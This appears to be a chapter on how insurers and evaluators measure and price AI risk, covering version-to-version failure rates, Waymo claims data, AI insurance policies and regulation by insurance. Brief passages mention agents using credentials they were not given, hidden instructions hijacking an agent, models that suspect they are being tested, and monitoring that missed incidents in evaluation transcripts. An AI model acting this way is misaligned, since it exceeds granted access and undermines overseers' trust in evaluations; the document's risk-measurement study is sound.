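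Giving recent data more weight works better for common failures than for rare ones. If the weight of old data halves every four months, even an endless record carries only as much weight as about six months of current data. Little is lost when usage is growing quickly, because most of the record is recent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that usage of the most advanced AI systems grew by about 350% a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate nearly four-fifths of all uses in a three-year record fall in the final year. But a loss that happens once in ten years will probably not appear in six months of data, and in a ten-year record the weight of the oldest data would have halved 30 times.

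### Failure rates can jump between versions

Trend factors assume fairly smooth change, but a failure rate can change abruptly when a new version replaces an old one. If an agent uses credentials it was not given in 36% of test scenarios, and its next version does so in 3%, applying the old rate to the new version would overestimate its failure rate by a factor of 12.

As described earlier, OpenAI measured a larger jump in the other direction, an 18-fold increase in extremist content from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though from a very low base. A trend fitted to several versions would be of little use if the next version could raise or lower the rate by a factor of ten. But nine of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 were more stable, having changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

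Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that incidents per use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses grew. A typical case in 2022 was a chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. If the average loss per incident has risen more than fivefold, the expected loss per use has risen too, even though each use is much less likely to go wrong. The paper cautions that its data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of incident.

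### Can tests replace old claims?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using tests in place of the missing claims history. Running an agent on realistic tasks would supply its probability of failure, red-teaming would indicate how large a loss could be, and records of actual use would supply the exposure. These tests describe the current system, while a claims history averages over several old ones. However, insurers pay for losses, and learning how well test failures predict losses requires claims. The model may have changed by the time those claims arrive. Red-teaming also gives only a lower limit on the worst possible loss.

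Tests can also make old claims more useful. A developer could run the old and new versions on the same tasks and multiply the old claims by the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one. If the old version fails 0.9% of the time and the new one fails 0.3%, 60 old claims become 20. The developer could also replay the inputs behind past incidents and count how many the new version repeats. Both methods have the same gap as the jewellery claims, because the record contains no incidents that only the new version could cause.

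Shorter policy or approval periods limit how out of date an estimate can become. If a hazard doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during an annual policy but only by a factor of 1.7 during a three-month one. But three months provide only a quarter as much evidence, so if no losses occur, the rule of three gives an upper bound four times as high. For AI, it makes more sense to end an approval when the model, its tools or its permissions change than on a fixed date. Ending an approval works only if someone can withdraw the system, which is impossible for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

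Continuous monitoring can quickly reveal changes in use, for example when a customer-service agent starts to give financial advice. It takes longer to reveal a change in the failure rate when failures are rarer. Suppose an agent performs a million actions a day and its failure rate rises tenfold. If the rate goes from one in a million to ten in a million, daily failures rise from one to ten, and the developer will notice almost at once. If it goes from one in a billion to ten in a billion, the developer will wait 100 days on average to see a single failure, even at the higher rate.

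Monitoring can also miss failures that are already in the records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity evaluations after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

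The most thorough response is to re-estimate the failure rate for every version. This is practical for short tasks that a computer can grade, but evidence doesn't accumulate from one version to the next. A developer who can run a million tests between releases can't show a failure rate below about three in a million, however many years the testing continues. To show a lower rate, an evaluator has to use some information from earlier versions.

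### What might stay the same

The cost of a particular kind of failure probably changes least. If an agent leaks 10,000 medical records, the damage depends mostly on the records and the law, not on which version of the agent leaked them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests estimating such costs from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, which gives evaluators a much longer history to draw on. But a new permission can raise the cost by giving the agent access to a million records instead of 10,000.

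Insurers often assume that large claims make up a stable share of losses in the long run. In Werner and Modlin's example, the part of claims above $1 million ranged from 0% to 6.2% of other losses in single years and averaged 1.6% over 15 years. The insurer can estimate those other losses from recent data and add 1.6% for the part above $1 million. This share may not be stable for AI, because incidents per use seem to be falling while the maximum loss grows.

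There is little evidence on whether the shape of the tail, ξ, stays the same between versions of a model. Zhou's four models had similar values of ξ once the scores were on a suitable scale, but they were not successive versions of one model, and the scores measured toxicity, not losses. Schwarzer and Niekum's worst forecasts were too low by a factor of 5 for one model and 246 for another, which suggests that the tails of elicitation probabilities can vary considerably. Keeping ξ fixed from one version to the next would be convenient, as it is for wave heights, and an evaluator can at least test the assumption by running thousands of queries on both versions.

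The ranking of uses by risk may be more stable than the failure rates. In Abhishek and colleagues' data, the choice of prompt explained more of the variation in harm scores than the choice of model, so prompts that produce high harm scores with one model often do so with others. A developer could check whether the ranking is stable by comparing how the same uses rank for two successive versions. If the rankings agree, the old data can help show where to concentrate new tests, though they can't provide the new failure rates. The ranking would still need revision whenever an agent gained new powers. For example, customer service might rise from near the bottom to near the top if an agent that could only answer questions became able to move money.

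## What have insurers been able to measure and price so far?

To price cover for an AI system, an insurer wants a claims record large enough to trust and recent enough to describe the current system. Driverless taxis come closest to having one. Waymo runs them in several American cities, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers.

### Claims per million miles

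*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compares third-party liability claims per mile for Waymo's cars, driven with nobody at the wheel, and for private cars. In these claims, other people demand payment because they say the car injured them or damaged their property. The data on private cars came from Swiss Re's records, matched by zip code, which contained more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles.

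Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, 76% below the human rate of 3.26. It had no bodily-injury claims, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. Drivers with average human risk would have no injury claims over that distance about 1.5% of the time, so the result was encouraging, but the sample was small.

A second study, in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It added a baseline that is harder to beat, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. The claim counts and reductions in the table come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), and the other figures can be calculated from them.

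| Over 25.3 million miles | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Expected from all human drivers | about 75 | about 25 |
| Expected from drivers of newer cars | about 64 | about 20 |
| Reduction against all drivers | 88% | 92% |
| 95% interval for that reduction | 77% to 95% | 71% to 99% |
| Reduction against newer cars | 86% | 90% |

The intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's small counts. The human baseline is so large that it adds almost no sampling error, but it can still be the wrong comparison. Matching by zip code is approximate because a private-car policy records where the driver lives, not where they drive. Private cars also use motorways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile, and Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. That probably made the comparison harder for Waymo. Injury claims can arrive late because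 California gives an injured person two years to sue, so the latest months of a claims record are always incomplete.

Waymo and Swiss Re staff carried out the first study, and Waymo collaborated on the second, so neither is independent. Even so, fairly large errors in the baseline would not eliminate a reduction of this size. If the human figure for bodily injury were double the true value, Waymo would still have 84% fewer claims.

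### Newer figures, for crashes

The 2024 study appears to be the latest comparison of claims. Newer data cover crashes, regardless of who caused them. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. Its cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. They were in about 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,020 expected.

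The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To account for this difference, the researchers read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

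IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%. In San Francisco, though, IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crashes and different periods, but the choice of human baseline probably matters too. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used an average for the whole urban area.

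In Waymo's own data, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies report their crashes but not all their miles. Its researchers attributed 50 reportable crashes to Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that record is good or bad.

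### What the record can't show about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time for the fleet |
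|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row uses the rule of three, and the last allows a one in five chance that the test misses the improvement. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If a death like that counts, the distance in the first row rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths to about 580 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of fatal crashes.

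The 11 billion miles in the last row are what it takes to demonstrate a modest improvement, and larger improvements take far fewer. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give about an 87% chance of showing that they were safer. Waymo drove nearly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it could reach 580 million in under two years. The calculation assumes that the software stays equally safe throughout.

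Two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles are therefore strong evidence about ordinary injuries but weak evidence about deaths. They are even weaker evidence about the risk that a faulty update would make the whole fleet misjudge the same junction on the same day.

### From a record to a price

Insurers already price robotaxi coverage by the mile, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). It is harder to decide what to charge in a city where the cars have never driven.

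Jang approached this with credibility theory, using 648 crashes that Waymo reported over 116 million miles in four cities. More than 90% of those miles were in three of the cities, and within each city they were spread thinly over many software versions. In its simplest form, the weight on a city's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

Here N is the number of claims in that city, and τ measures how much the true rates differ between cities, on a logarithmic scale. If τ is 0.5, a city's true rate typically differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6. The city's own record then gets a weight of one-third if it has two claims and about 0.7 if it has nine.

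Jang's full model gave each city's own crashes a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the other cities. Low weights can mean that data are scarce, that the cities are alike, or both. Combining the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one separately. Jang also tried relying more on data from cities with similar roads and traffic, as an insurer would want to do for Miami or Boston, but calculated that detecting the benefit would take about twelve cities.

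Some insurers want more than crash rates before they change their prices. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. Larger losses per crash could offset much of the benefit of fewer crashes. In *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, 2026), an underwriter warns that fewer injuries may not reduce liability losses in American courts, where juries sometimes award very large sums.

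Suppose human drivers cost their liability insurers six cents a mile, and driverless cars have 90% fewer claims per mile, with the same average claim size. The cost falls to 0.6 cents a mile, or about $1.6 million over Waymo's 271 million miles. A single award of $243 million, the size of the verdict against Tesla mentioned earlier, would add 90 cents a mile. Nine or ten claims can be enough to establish that crashes are rarer, but they are almost no help in estimating how often a jury would award that much.

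A note in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* lists the same shift towards product liability and larger awards. It adds new risk factors, including whether cars stop working in fog or a power cut and whether each car runs current software. Insurers are going ahead despite these gaps. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that the two companies, Waymo and Allianz Partners, agreed in September 2026 to develop fleet, general liability and product liability cover for a service in Germany.

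### What driverless taxis have and software agents lack

Four features made the claims comparison possible, and software agents have none of them to the same degree.

| Feature | Driverless taxis | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles, which the operator logs | Queries or actions, which differ greatly in risk |
| Human baseline | Claims from billions of miles of private driving | Few records of how often employees make the same mistakes |
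| Liability | Long practice in deciding who pays after a crash | Few rulings on who pays for an agent's error |
| Claims | Frequent and mostly small | Scattered across many kinds of policy |

Some of these problems can be solved for narrow jobs. A company could audit 20,000 refunds decided by employees and 20,000 decided by an AI agent, then compare the money lost per refund. Within weeks, it would have a unit of exposure, the refund, and a human baseline. It would still have no baseline for work that no person did before, such as reading every message a company receives.

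### What insurers say they cover

The published evidence on language models and agents is mostly about the insurance policies themselves. Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, from invented facts to poisoned training data, and 26 insurance items: 14 products written for AI, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations of threat and item, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, and settled disagreements by choosing the more cautious answer. Leung and colleagues also sort AI perils into four groups.

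| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Expressly covered | A model's performance declines as the real world drifts away from its training data |
| Silently covered | Hidden instructions hijack an agent, and a cyber policy doesn't say whether that counts as unauthorised access |
| Excluded | A claim arises from generative AI, and the liability policy carries an exclusion for it |
| Outside ordinary insurance | One faulty model causes losses for many policyholders at once |

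The fourth group also includes agents that can read private data, receive untrusted content and send messages out, a combination that makes them almost inherently vulnerable to data theft. Leung and colleagues think such agents need better controls before anyone insures them. The group's other member is a company that deliberately exaggerates what its AI can do. Insurers would treat that exaggeration like any other intentional act. Leung and colleagues regard only the shared model failure as a new problem for insurance.

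AI insurers have also specialised. In their public materials, Munich Re emphasises declining model performance, Armilla emphasises invented facts and AI liability, and Coalition emphasises deepfake fraud. This suggests that insurers find some AI risks easier to handle than others. It doesn't show that anyone has measured those risks, because an insurer can cover a risk it can't estimate if it sets a low enough limit on payouts.

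The matrix also records what insurers advertise, which may differ from what they would pay. Leung and colleagues count a threat as covered if a product page names it, even though the contract might limit that coverage. They therefore call their count of covered threats an upper bound.

### A policy that pays on a test score

One kind of AI insurance, which covers model performance, is based on direct measurement. Munich Re has sold it since 2018 under the name aiSure. Performance guarantees generally pay out when a model does worse than its seller promised.

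Suppose a software company promises that its model will misread no more than 2% of a customer's invoices, and an insurer agrees to pay $1 million for any month when the measured rate is higher. In past months the rate averaged 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the monthly rates follow a normal distribution, the rate will exceed 2% in about 0.6% of months, and the expected cost is $6,200 a month. If the standard deviation is really 0.3 points, the rate will exceed 2% in about 4.8% of months, and the expected cost is $48,000 a month.

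The insurer can estimate the frequency from tests on the actual system, and it knows the severity because the contract fixes it. But the fixed $1 million doesn't measure the customer's actual loss, which could be far higher if the customer pays a fraudulent invoice after a misreading, or almost nothing if the customer catches every mistake.

### Losses that nobody records as AI losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning it falls under cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By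 2020, Lloyd's of London had begun to require property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

Silent cover makes losses harder to measure as well as to price. Leung and colleagues point out that a claim over an invented legal citation may look like professional negligence, and a fake video of an executive may look like ordinary crime. If insurers file the claims under those headings, nobody can later count the ones that involved AI.

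Insurers may also be overestimating how well their customers manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is large, but the surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't prove that the underwriters are wrong.

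Exclusions make clear that a policy doesn't cover AI losses. The data company Verisk has published standard wording that excludes losses arising from generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. An exclusion protects the insurer from losses it can't price, but it also stops the insurer from learning about them, because a business that knows it isn't covered won't report the incident. The claims record for AI therefore stays empty.

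Information on what insurers have paid is even scarcer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that regulators encourage or require insurers to report how many AI policies they have sold, the premiums they have collected and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Those figures would help mainly with frequent losses. An insurer that pays out 30% of its premiums in each of its first three years may have overestimated the risk, or it may not yet have had the bad year that the other 70% is meant to cover.

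### Evaluation scores in place of claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" and compares them to the tests in which hired experts try to break into a company's network before a cyber insurer sets its price. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that would benefit if other insurers accepted tests as a basis for prices. The other contributors, who include staff of insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, don't necessarily endorse the whole paper.

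Here insurers borrow from AI evaluation, using an evaluator's measured failure rate in place of the claims data they lack. If an agent wrongly approves 0.5% of refunds in a realistic test, handles 100,000 refunds a year, and each mistake costs $200, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Anything that makes the test unrepresentative, such as persistent attackers or a model that suspects it is being tested, also distorts the premium.

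A more cautious insurer might use the scores only to compare customers. Suppose it charges $50,000 a year for professional liability cover, and tests show that one firm's agent makes half as many errors as a typical agent. If errors of the kind tested account for 40% of expected claims, and the rest come from fraud, outages and contract disputes, the firm should get a discount of 20%, or $10,000, not 50%. The insurer can learn the 40% only from claims, but this takes far fewer claims than estimating each firm's risk from scratch.

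An AI developer can cite a low premium as independent evidence that its model is safe only if the insurer based the premium on more than the developer's own test results. For example, the insurer might have run its own tests, inspected the safeguards or seen claims that the developer hasn't. Even then, the premium reflects only the losses that the policy covers, up to its limit.

### Incidents per use

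*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also tries to estimate the trend in AI risk from public information. It builds an index of incidents and an index of usage, then divides the first by the second. The earlier estimate that incidents per use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025 comes from this ratio.

The paper discusses biases in both indices, which could greatly change the estimated fall. Suppose journalists and databases recorded a tenth of all incidents in 2023 but only a twentieth in 2025, because a chatbot's mistake was no longer news. The true fall would then be 60%. If the usage index also overstated growth by a factor of two, perhaps because a growing share of the activity was automated and trivial, the true fall would be only 20%. Biases could also make the fall look too small. If the share of incidents recorded had instead doubled, the true fall would be 90%.

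The paper recalculates the index without one or two of its components. This shows whether the result depends on a single data source, but it can't detect a bias shared by all the incident sources. Waymo's crash rate is more trustworthy because American law requires crash reports and the company logs every mile. For language models, neither the number of incidents nor the amount of use is recorded as reliably.

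The count also mixes very different kinds of incident, so an insurer that covers only customer-service agents couldn't use the rate to set a price.

### Leaving out the upstream provider

The paper advises insurers to exclude, for now, accumulation risks that they can't insure, such as failures of upstream model providers, because one failure could cause losses for many policyholders. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but couldn't readily price a provider's mistake that hit many companies at once.

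In the earlier three-event table, the agent that corrupts its customers' records costs an average of $1 million a year, and the popular model that fails at many companies costs $10 million. An insurer that covers the first and excludes the second has priced about a tenth of their combined average loss. Its premium may be accurate and its business sound, but anyone who uses that premium to measure the harm from AI will badly underestimate the harm.

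The exclusion may also be hard to apply. Most agents run on another company's model, so many of their errors are in some sense failures of the provider, and a broadly worded exclusion would leave the customer with very little cover. If the exclusion applies only when the same fault affects many policyholders within a short period, the insurer has to find out quickly whether scattered claims have one cause. The paper suggests that contracts specify what links separate losses into a single event, but that works only if investigators can trace each loss to a particular fault.

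For larger disasters, the paper suggests options beyond ordinary insurance: a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government guarantees. It still predicts that ordinary companies will be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

### Do insurers' measurements reduce harm?

Some scholars argue that insurers can act as private regulators, because they lose money when their customers cause harm. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, require safeguards, inspect premises and pay for safety research. Others reply that insurance makes customers less careful and that insurers often do little about it.

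*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs the harm insurance causes by making companies less careful against the harm insurers prevent. Suppose an uninsured company causes $10 million of harm a year, and this rises to $12 million because the company takes less care once it is insured. If the insurer's inspections and conditions then reduce the harm to $9 million, insurance has produced a net reduction of $1 million. If they reduce it only to $11 million, the insurer can truthfully say that it prevented $1 million of losses, but the public would have been better off without the policy.

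According to Trout, insurance can help most where something already makes companies take too little care, such as being unable to pay for all the harm they might do. For example, if a developer with $10 billion in assets had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss would be $10 million a year. An insurer that had to cover the first $50 billion would have an expected loss of $50 million a year, and so a stronger reason to demand safeguards.

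Overconfident founders, a race for market share and the hope of a government rescue can have a similar effect. Trout finds the greatest potential in catastrophes that harm bystanders, because customers have little reason to punish a company for risks to strangers. Trout proposes a law requiring major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from one specialised mutual insurer. Trout discloses a job at an AI insurer and says the company didn't fund the research.

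Insurers are least able to measure these risks. If a safeguard cut the developer's risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, an insurer could not detect the difference from any realistic claims record. The insurer would have a strong motive to reduce the risk but would depend on AI evaluators to tell it whether a safeguard worked. Trout lists a risk's novelty and predictability among the factors that determine whether insurers achieve their potential.

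Sceptics draw on the record of cyber insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the general case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI in 2025. In Trout's summary, such critics say that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

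Legal secrecy after a data breach directly limits what insurers can measure. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches and found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation and discourage written reports, because an opponent might obtain them in a lawsuit. The insurer then pays the claim without learning in detail what went wrong, so it can't tell which safeguard would have prevented the breach.

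Insurers' claims files can help prevent accidents without an estimate of the tail of the loss distribution, if they contain enough detail to find each accident's cause. In the 1980s, when American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, their professional society began to collect these files. Reviewers read the cases one by one and found many patients whose breathing had failed without anyone noticing in time, which better monitoring could often have prevented. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits this Closed Claims Project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Monitoring equipment was spreading through operating theatres at the same time, so the project's share of the improvement is uncertain.

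The paper proposes that AI insurers do something similar by requiring a structured forensic report before settling any major claim. Policyholders may resist, for the same reason that breach lawyers avoid written reports. The anaesthetists avoided this problem by using only closed claims, often years after the injury. But by the time an AI claim closed, the developer would probably have replaced the model that caused it.
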